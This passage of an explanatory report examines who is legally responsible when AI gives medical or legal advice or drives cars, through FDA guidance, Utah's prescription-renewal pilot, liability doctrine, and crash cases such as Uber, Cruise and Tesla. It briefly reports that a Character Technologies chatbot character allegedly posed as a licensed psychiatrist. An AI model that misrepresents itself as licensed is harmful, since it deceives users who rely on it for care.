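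The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation failed the third condition, which gave developers a reason to pad their lists with options no doctor would choose. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules without asking Congress. *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (Bornstein and Lopez, 2026) adds that the FDA dropped its earlier statement that any risk score for a specific disease counts as a specific diagnosis or directive. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance does not fundamentally deregulate the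 software, since many older policies remain.

Language models fit the fourth condition badly. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used, and which facts about the patient are missing. A language model can write a fluent justification for whatever it recommends, but the justification may not describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor can still compare the advice with a published guideline, which may be enough to meet the condition. But checking takes time, and the FDA warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, which may differ from what they do in a busy clinic.

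### One model in four jobs

Suppose four businesses build on the same language model. Each receives the question from the drug case, whether a patient can safely take a sleeping tablet with an allergy medicine, and each time the model wrongly answers yes.

The first business runs a general chatbot. *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. The FDA is the natural authority because a medical board has no licence holder to discipline. But the chatbot is a device only if its maker intends it for medical use, and the best evidence of that intent is usually what the maker says about it. A company can therefore weaken the FDA's claim to jurisdiction by stating that its chatbot does not diagnose or treat anyone.

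When deciding whether a product is a device, the FDA can consider its design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, as well as any disclaimer. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues on this basis that ChatGPT Health is a device. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026 for users who want to connect their medical records, and describes it as support for medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. The argument is fairly strong for a service that invites people to upload their test results. It is weaker where it treats a lack of safeguards against medical questions as proof of a medical purpose, because a maker may tolerate a use without intending it, and the same test might make a search engine a device.

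The FDA has shown little interest in testing the point. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in January that companies whose software was "simply providing information" needed no FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way. For a chatbot built around medical records, the problem therefore seems to be more that the FDA has chosen not to use its authority than that it lacks it.

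The second business sells an app for better sleep. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy life. The app's maker may claim that it helps users "manage stress", and even that tracking sleep, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. The maker may not claim that the app treats an anxiety disorder, even if the code is identical.

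The FDA considers a product's functions as well as its slogans. A product loses its wellness status if its functions include guidance on treatment, so an app that answers the question about sleeping tablets probably no longer qualifies. But a language model has no fixed list of functions. An app built on one may talk about bedtimes for months and then give treatment advice because one user asked for it.

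The test for low risk is also poorly suited to conversation. A product fails if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses something that could be dangerous without specific controls, such as a laser. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user might fail on the last criterion, but the FDA's examples of unsafe products involve physical hazards such as implants, sunlamps and electrical stimulation.

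Reason (2025) argues that mental health chatbots are clearly not devices because they teach general coping skills and do not claim to treat any condition. That is a reasonable reading of a test based on claims, but such a test does little to measure danger. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that when the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression, they hesitated to recommend it for high-risk patients without a clinician's oversight. A company that claims to treat depression would have to satisfy such experts, but it might avoid their review by offering the same conversations as wellness support. The FTC could still act if the company's advertising misled customers.

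The third business sells advice to doctors. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions, when a professional receives them, among its examples of software that is not a device. If the product meets the other conditions, the doctor who passes on the wrong answer is responsible to the medical board and to the patient. The maker's wording still matters here, though less than the audience. Several of the FDA's examples involve recommendations that a professional should review, revise and finalise, and any developer can put that instruction in its manual. The version that the FDA does not regulate may protect the patient better, because a doctor is likely to know that both medicines cause drowsiness.

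The fourth business offers an agent that decides whether to renew the patient's sleeping tablets. No professional reads its recommendation, so the exclusion does not apply and the FDA could treat it as a device. States also license doctors to decide whether a patient should stay on a drug. Labels still matter here, though they should matter least in this case because the patient gets the tablets whatever the maker calls the agent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes routine renewals as "administrative work", which makes them sound as though they don't require a medical licence.

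### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah has tried the fourth use on real patients. In January 2026 its AI policy office approved a 12-month pilot in which an agent built by Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The case for the pilot is that patients sometimes run out of medicine because a doctor is too expensive or too hard to reach.

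The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law strictly allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the state requirements for a pilot, and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. But a state cannot waive federal law, so the pilot depends on the FDA continuing to hold back.

Doctors were to review the agent's output for the first 250 patients, and the system must pass some cases to a human. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim at launch that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, which measure something different. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about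 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%), or roughly one in 15, the agent would have renewed a prescription that a doctor would not have renewed in the same way.

That figure does not mean that one patient in 15 would have come to harm, because doctors also disagree with one another and some of the disagreements may have been minor. On the other hand, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The sample is also too small to show that the agent is safe. Even if reviewers found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250) at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent handling 100,000 renewals a year would make about 1,200 dangerous ones.

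The drug case suggests another weakness in that the agent may not know what else a patient takes. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. It compared the agent's information with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many doctors also decide on incomplete records. Requiring access to records would help the agent identify other prescriptions, but perhaps not an allergy medicine bought in a supermarket.

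*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the state to halt the pilot. The board could discipline a doctor who renewed prescriptions carelessly, but another office runs this programme. Even so, it is clearer who must prevent and investigate harm in the pilot than with the general chatbot, because the pilot has a named company, a named public office and a written agreement between them. Doctronic has also said that it bought malpractice insurance for the system. The weakness is that the same office chose the experiment and has to judge it.

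### Laws against posing as a clinician

Other states have tried to keep AI out of professional roles, starting with mental health.

| State | Rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, from May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must tell users that they are not human, and their makers may not sell users' health data | Consumer protection officials |
| Nevada, from July 2025 | Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care | State health officials, with penalties up to $15,000 |
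| Illinois, from August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it; professionals may use AI for support but not to make therapeutic decisions | The state's licensing department, with fines up to $10,000 |
| California, from January 2026 | Developers and deployers may not use terms or design features that imply a health care licence | The relevant professional board |

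California's law addresses the licensing board's problem in the drug case by letting a board act against a company that holds no licence. But it applies only when a product gives the impression of being licensed, so a chatbot can lawfully give the same dangerous answer if it never suggests that it is a pharmacist. Illinois regulates the activity itself, which makes a disclaimer less useful there. Yet its law exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so makers of wellness apps can avoid it in a familiar way, by not claiming to offer therapy.

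Enforcement cases have also focused on false claims rather than the quality of medical advice. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records and had advertised an extremely low rate of serious errors. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy. In 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company in the *Garcia* case, alleging that one of its chatbot characters had posed as a licensed psychiatrist. A false claim is easier to prove than bad medicine because a prosecutor can present the advertisement or the invented licence number without calling a medical expert. But a company can then comply by changing what its software says about itself without changing the medical advice it gives.

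There is a similar dispute about legal software. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer said it had to answer a stream of meritless filings. Unlike most patients, it was a third party, and the advice cost it money because the woman followed it. The FTC avoided the licensing question in an earlier case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Legal software has no equivalent of the FDA, so if a chatbot's advice does not count as practising law, nobody has to examine the chatbot before it is sold.

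### Could a machine hold a licence?

If software does a doctor's work, regulators might examine it like a doctor. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that considers a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians qualify, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a developer would first give the device standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect care, or by having it talk to actors playing patients. After release, the developer might repeat the tests and have clinicians review samples of the device's work.

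The amount of evidence would depend on how much the software does by itself, from offering information to acting without supervision, and on how bad the consequences of an error would be. On this scale, the agent that renews prescriptions ranks above the doctor's adviser even though they contain the same model. The scale is a better measure than the maker's advertising, but it applies only to devices, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. The agency also leaves open whether agents need additional oversight.

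The legal basis is uncertain too. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly sets aside the question of whether the agency would need new powers. Some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The consultation closed in October with more than 500 comments, which expressed widely different views.

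Others would ask legislators to create a new category. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license practitioners. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Requiring both authorities to agree has an advantage over Utah's arrangement, where one waived its rules and the other did not intervene. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

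Comparing language models with doctors is helpful for thinking about testing but misleading about discipline. An examiner can test a few hundred facts and infer that a medical student knows thousands more, because people who can manage a difficult diagnosis rarely fail at easy ones. Language models have less predictable weaknesses, so a good examination result supports a narrower conclusion about what they can do. Licensing also disciplines doctors because they fear losing their licences, but a model has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a company.

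According to Covington's account, the FDA expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate it, even if another firm supplies the underlying model. The supplier could file technical information with the FDA, but only voluntarily. If the supplier changes the model without warning, the device maker may be offering a product that differs substantially from the version that was evaluated. The FDA has asked how device makers could use contracts and technical controls to detect such changes. Unless the supplier agrees to give notice of changes, a small device maker will be responsible for a component it cannot inspect.

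### Who pays the patient?

A doctor who uses AI still owes the patient reasonable care. In the drug case, a doctor who accepted the adviser's answer without thinking would probably lose a malpractice suit. If good doctors would also have missed the error, the doctor was not negligent. The patient then has to seek compensation from the hospital, which may have chosen or maintained the software carelessly, or from the developer.

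The Federation of State Medical Boards recommended in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations. Provider groups, however, have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is persuasive for hidden faults, which a family doctor has no means of finding. But even if the FDA requires a developer to test a device, a state court still decides in a malpractice case whether the doctor should have noticed the error.

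The *learned intermediary* rule, which most states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, can protect the developer. Under this rule, a maker fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Suppose the adviser's manual warns that the model often misses interactions with over-the-counter medicines. The patient could not easily sue the developer for failing to warn patients directly, but might still be able to claim that the software was badly designed. The rule makes little sense for a chatbot or an agent that deals with the patient without a doctor, and a developer that removes the doctor to save money should lose the rule's protection.

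The second rule is *pre-emption*, under which federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred his claims because the catheter had passed *premarket approval*, the FDA's strictest review, and a jury could not impose different safety requirements. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

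Most AI devices have reached the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, that this review generally does not block injury claims, noting that it took the FDA about 20 hours on average, against 1,200 for premarket approval. Pre-emption therefore protects few AI developers today. It could matter much more if the FDA decided that autonomous prescribing agents were dangerous enough to need premarket approval. People harmed by the most closely examined agents would then have the least chance of compensation, unless Congress provided it in another way. Makers of ordinary chatbots cannot use this defence, because their products are not devices.

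#### What courts have decided so far

In a 2024 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University examined how such cases turn out. They screened about 800 American court decisions about software and injury, inside and outside health care, and analysed the 51 that concerned physical injuries. Very few involved AI, so most of the evidence comes from cases about conventional software.

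The health care cases fell into three groups. In the first, patients blamed software that hospitals used to manage care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a family claimed that the design of an ordering system had led staff to delay monitoring a patient after surgery. A lower court dismissed the claim, but an appeals court revived it. In the second group, patients sued doctors who had relied on software to make treatment decisions. In the third, patients blamed faulty software inside devices such as implants or surgical robots. Claims against developers often faced the usual obstacles to product liability for software.

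Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge the risk of each tool separately, considering how likely it is to make errors, whether someone would notice them in time, how much harm they could do, and how likely victims would be to win compensation. On the first three measures, the agent is riskier than the doctor's adviser because nobody checks its answer before the patient takes the tablet.

The review is good evidence of which arguments courts have accepted, but it cannot show how often AI harms patients or how often those patients receive money. It omits patients who never learned that software was involved and those who settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

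#### What jurors might decide

In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how ordinary people might judge a doctor who receives advice from AI. They asked 2,000 American adults to read one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either followed or rejected it. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably if they had followed it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting it and giving standard care. This contradicts the common advice that a doctor is always safest ignoring an AI system's unusual recommendations.

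In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
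| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist gained little protection when the AI agreed and looked much worse when it disagreed. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false reduced the last figure from 73% to about 49% in the brain-bleed story, but made much less difference in the cancer story. Keeping records of false alarms may therefore protect a hospital's doctors as well as its patients.

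These participants read a page on a screen, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts, but the differences between groups are more informative because participants were randomly assigned to the stories. Those differences suggest that doctors have a legal reason to follow an alarm even when they think it is wrong. If many do, patients will undergo unnecessary scans and biopsies, and the doctor's independent judgement, on which the FDA's fourth condition depends, will be a weaker safeguard.

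### The European approach

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation also starts from the *intended purpose*, the use the manufacturer declares. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik explain that a manufacturer can use disclaimers and product descriptions to argue that its chatbot has no medical function. The classification has greater consequences than in the United States because a second law depends on it. An AI system that needs outside assessment as a medical device generally also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data, risk management and documentation. A chatbot that isn't classified as a medical device usually avoids those duties too, and is subject mainly to general rules on AI models, transparency and consumer protection.

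EU law is stricter than US law about software that advises doctors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Philips, that software which uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it never touches the body. Under the current regulation, an independent organisation must normally assess software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. The same warning to a doctor about sleeping tablets can therefore require outside review in the EU but not in the United States.

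The two systems leave much the same gap for the patient's chatbot. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik would close it by presuming that software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance, unless the maker shows otherwise. This would shift the argument from what the maker wrote to what the product does. The presumption would probably cover a service like ChatGPT Health, which was not available in the EU when they wrote in June 2026. It is less certain that it would cover a general chatbot that has only what a user typed about two medicines.

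Recent EU reforms and proposals, by contrast, delay or loosen the requirements. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed lighter assessment for some software under the device rules, and proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws, and a single set of rules could make it clearer who has to check what. Protection would then depend on how much of the AI Act the Commission later wrote into device law.

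## Who is the driver of a car that drives itself?

Road law divides responsibility much as medicine does. One set of officials oversees the machine, and another licenses the person who uses it. In the United States, NHTSA, the agency that supervised the recall of the hackable Jeeps, sets vehicle safety standards and can make manufacturers fix defects. The states license drivers, and their police enforce the traffic rules. Almost every state also requires motorists to carry insurance against injuring others, which covers either a named driver or the owner's car.

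When someone sues after a crash, courts usually start with the driver. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes driver negligence as the main source of liability, with product liability for faults such as bad brakes a distant second. This suits ordinary cars because drivers cause most crashes, and a careless driver can lose their licence and has an insurer who can pay. When the car drives itself, the legal question is whether the product was badly designed. Different officials handle that question, and victims find bad design harder to prove than careless driving.

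### What breaks at each level

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do | Problem for the old split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Gives warnings, brakes in an emergency, or helps with either steering or speed | Drive | None |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Watch the road constantly | The legal driver has little to do and may stop watching |
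| 3 | Drives in some conditions | Take over when the car asks | The driver changes during the journey |
| 4 | Drives without help in a limited area or set of conditions | Nothing | Nobody is there to license, fine or sue for careless driving |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing | The same as Level 4, on every road |

At Level 2, the person is still legally the driver. Weil and colleagues cite *Brouse v. United States*, an old case about a collision between two planes, in which the court held that pilots must keep a constant lookout even when using autopilot. Some scholars think this standard is too harsh on motorists who reasonably rely on a system that works nearly all the time. At Level 3, the dispute is about timing, because responsibility may pass from the software to the person a few seconds before a crash.

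Level 4 includes robotaxis, for which the law needs a new answer to who is driving. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that, for a car without a steering wheel, it would interpret "driver" in its safety standards as the self-driving system. That helped engineers apply standards written for human drivers, but software cannot hold insurance or pay a fine. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) defines the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In a robotaxi that is presumably the company, though a lawyer could argue that it is the passenger who pressed the start button.

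Legal scholars also disagree about how courts should judge the software's driving. Under ordinary product liability, an injured pedestrian would have to show that the design was defective, which would probably require expensive experts. Some scholars would instead hold the manufacturer responsible if the car drove worse than a reasonable human driver. A pedestrian could then win by proving that the car ran a red light, without explaining why.

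### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed her at 39 miles per hour. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene if the system failed. According to Weil and colleagues, the camera facing her showed that she had been watching videos just before the crash. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to a television show on her phone.

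The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the experimental system was driving.

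The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its test drivers and inadequate measures against their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

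The old categories worked in a narrow sense, since the family received a payment and someone was prosecuted. Vasquez was also at fault, because watching the road was her whole job. But the case closely resembles a moral crumple zone. Traffic law gave prosecutors a familiar charge against the person in the driver's seat but no comparable charge against the people who had chosen the one-second delay. The clearest gap was in prevention, because no official had to examine the system before Uber tested it on public roads.

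### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had wrongly registered a side impact, and its makers had programmed it to clear the road after one.

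A human driving the Cruise car might also have hit the pedestrian. But Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. A human driver who dragged her might have faced prosecution for careless driving, but no person was driving the car.

The consequences for Cruise came mostly from how it described the crash. State officials said the company had shown them a video that ended before the dragging. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this was why the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Cruise's permit. Lawyers hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and a bad internet connection during the video call, and found no deliberate plan to deceive. Cruise had also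 left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, $500,000 for submitting a false report. It recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The woman received a settlement that press reports put at between $8 million and $12 million. Her case supports the view that existing law can compensate people injured by robotaxis. Her lawyers did not have to work out which of several businesses was responsible, because one company had designed, owned and operated the car. That company also had a rich parent company. The official response was less reassuring. If Cruise had reported every detail promptly, it would have avoided the fines for false reporting, and it is hard to identify a penalty it would have faced for the driving itself.

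### Key Largo, 2019

In Florida, a jury had to divide responsibility between a person and a Level 2 system. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

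McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs, who had already settled with McGee, argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

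The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's one-third share came to about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86 million share from Tesla. Without the punitive damages, they would receive a third of their losses from Tesla, plus whatever McGee and his insurers had agreed to pay.

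Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in late July.

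The verdict does not mean Tesla will share the blame whenever Autopilot is involved. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot. If the driver did that by mistake, Autopilot may have had little to do with the crash. The Florida jury, by contrast, evidently thought Tesla should have expected people like McGee to trust the system too much.

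### Britain's two laws

Britain started by deciding who pays. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car driving itself pulls out in front of a cyclist and breaks her leg, the insurer must compensate her first and can argue about blame later.

1. The cyclist claims against the car's insurer. She has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
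2. The insurer pays for her injury and her damaged bicycle, less a deduction if she was partly to blame.
3. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The Act also protects the person behind the wheel, whom ordinary liability insurance would not compensate for their own crash. That person gets nothing if the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car drive itself when it was inappropriate. The insurer may also refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but may then reclaim the money from the owner.

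This is a big improvement for the cyclist, because a company with lawyers and engineers now has the job of proving what went wrong. It does less to encourage safe design, because if insurers find it too expensive to sue manufacturers, they will raise premiums instead, and motorists will pay for the manufacturers' mistakes. The Act covers only injury and property damage, so a shop that loses trade when a crash closes the road still has no claim.

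The law had no practical effect at first. It applied only to vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves, and ministers had not listed any by the time Parliament revised the scheme.

#### Who answers for the driving

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the rest of the driver's responsibilities. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must agree to answer for how it drives. This *authorised self-driving entity*, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, must be of good repute and in good financial standing. The Act requires the government to set safety principles under which these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

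The Act distinguishes between two kinds of journey. Some need a *user-in-charge*, a person in a position to drive who can take over if the car signals them to. While the car drives itself, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, so if it speeds, the regulator pursues the company. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. Other journeys, such as robotaxi rides, need nobody inside who can drive. The Act requires these to have a licensed operator, which must oversee the vehicle and deal with breakdowns and emergencies.

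Regulators can fine the responsible company, require it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. On paper, these measures make someone responsible for preventing harm, investigating it and paying for it.

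Most of the regime is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, and decided to allow small pilots of taxi and bus services before then. The regime will not change much for systems like Autopilot, because a driver who has to watch the road is still the driver. But the Act prohibits companies from marketing such systems in ways that could make people think the car can drive itself, which addresses one of the complaints in the Florida case.

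### Germany's supervisor

German law already had a way to compensate victims. The registered keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries it causes, whoever is driving, and must carry insurance that victims can claim against directly. When parliament legalised cars with automated driving functions in 2017, it doubled the usual limits on that liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage.

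In 2021 Germany also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, on condition that each has a *technical supervisor*. The supervisor must be a human who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve a proposed manoeuvre when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every vehicle all the time, but must respond when one signals a problem. The keeper must ensure that someone does this job, and the insurance must cover the supervisor too.

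A named human supervisor is easy to hold responsible, which makes the idea both attractive and dangerous. If one supervisor oversees many vehicles and approves a bad manoeuvre based on a poor video image, prosecutors may blame that person as they blamed Vasquez. This doesn't affect the victim's compensation, because the keeper's insurer has to pay whether or not the supervisor was careless.

### California's tickets for companies

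For years, police in California who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Parking was never a problem, because the vehicle's owner is responsible for the fine. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that San Francisco gave Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. The fines totalled $957,008, or about $115 each. They do not seem to have had much effect on Waymo's parking, since the company received almost as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, although its fleet may also have grown.

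Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The State Assembly's paper points out several weaknesses. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and eventually lose their licence. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules don't explain how police could check that the manufacturer had passed the notice on, so the DMV may learn of an offence only from the manufacturer that committed it.

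The notices can still have consequences. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* quotes the DMV as warning that repeated or severe violations may lead to increasingly strong measures, up to suspending or revoking a permit. That threat became more credible in April 2026, when the state finalised new rules for driverless vehicles. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, a step so drastic that in August 2023 it instead asked Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can now restrict a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

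Companies must also submit a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. California's DMV will examine it before granting a permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that NHTSA has for years only encouraged companies to publish their own safety assessments, and does not approve them. A rule like California's might have revealed Uber's one-second delay before the car reached a public road in Arizona.

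| Place | Who answers for the driving | Who pays an injured stranger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity, or a licensed operator for some duties | The vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money | Full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | Keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor, each with set duties | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | In force since 2021 for driverless vehicles |
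| California | The manufacturer, which holds the permit | Whoever the victim can prove is liable | New rules adopted in April 2026 |

### What Washington requires

Congress has tried for years to write national rules. The House passed a bill in 2017, but the Senate never did, and House members were working on another in early 2026. Covington reported in May that politicians in California and Washington had promised to overturn the new state rules. But in November California was still using its powers, and companies faced different rules in different states.

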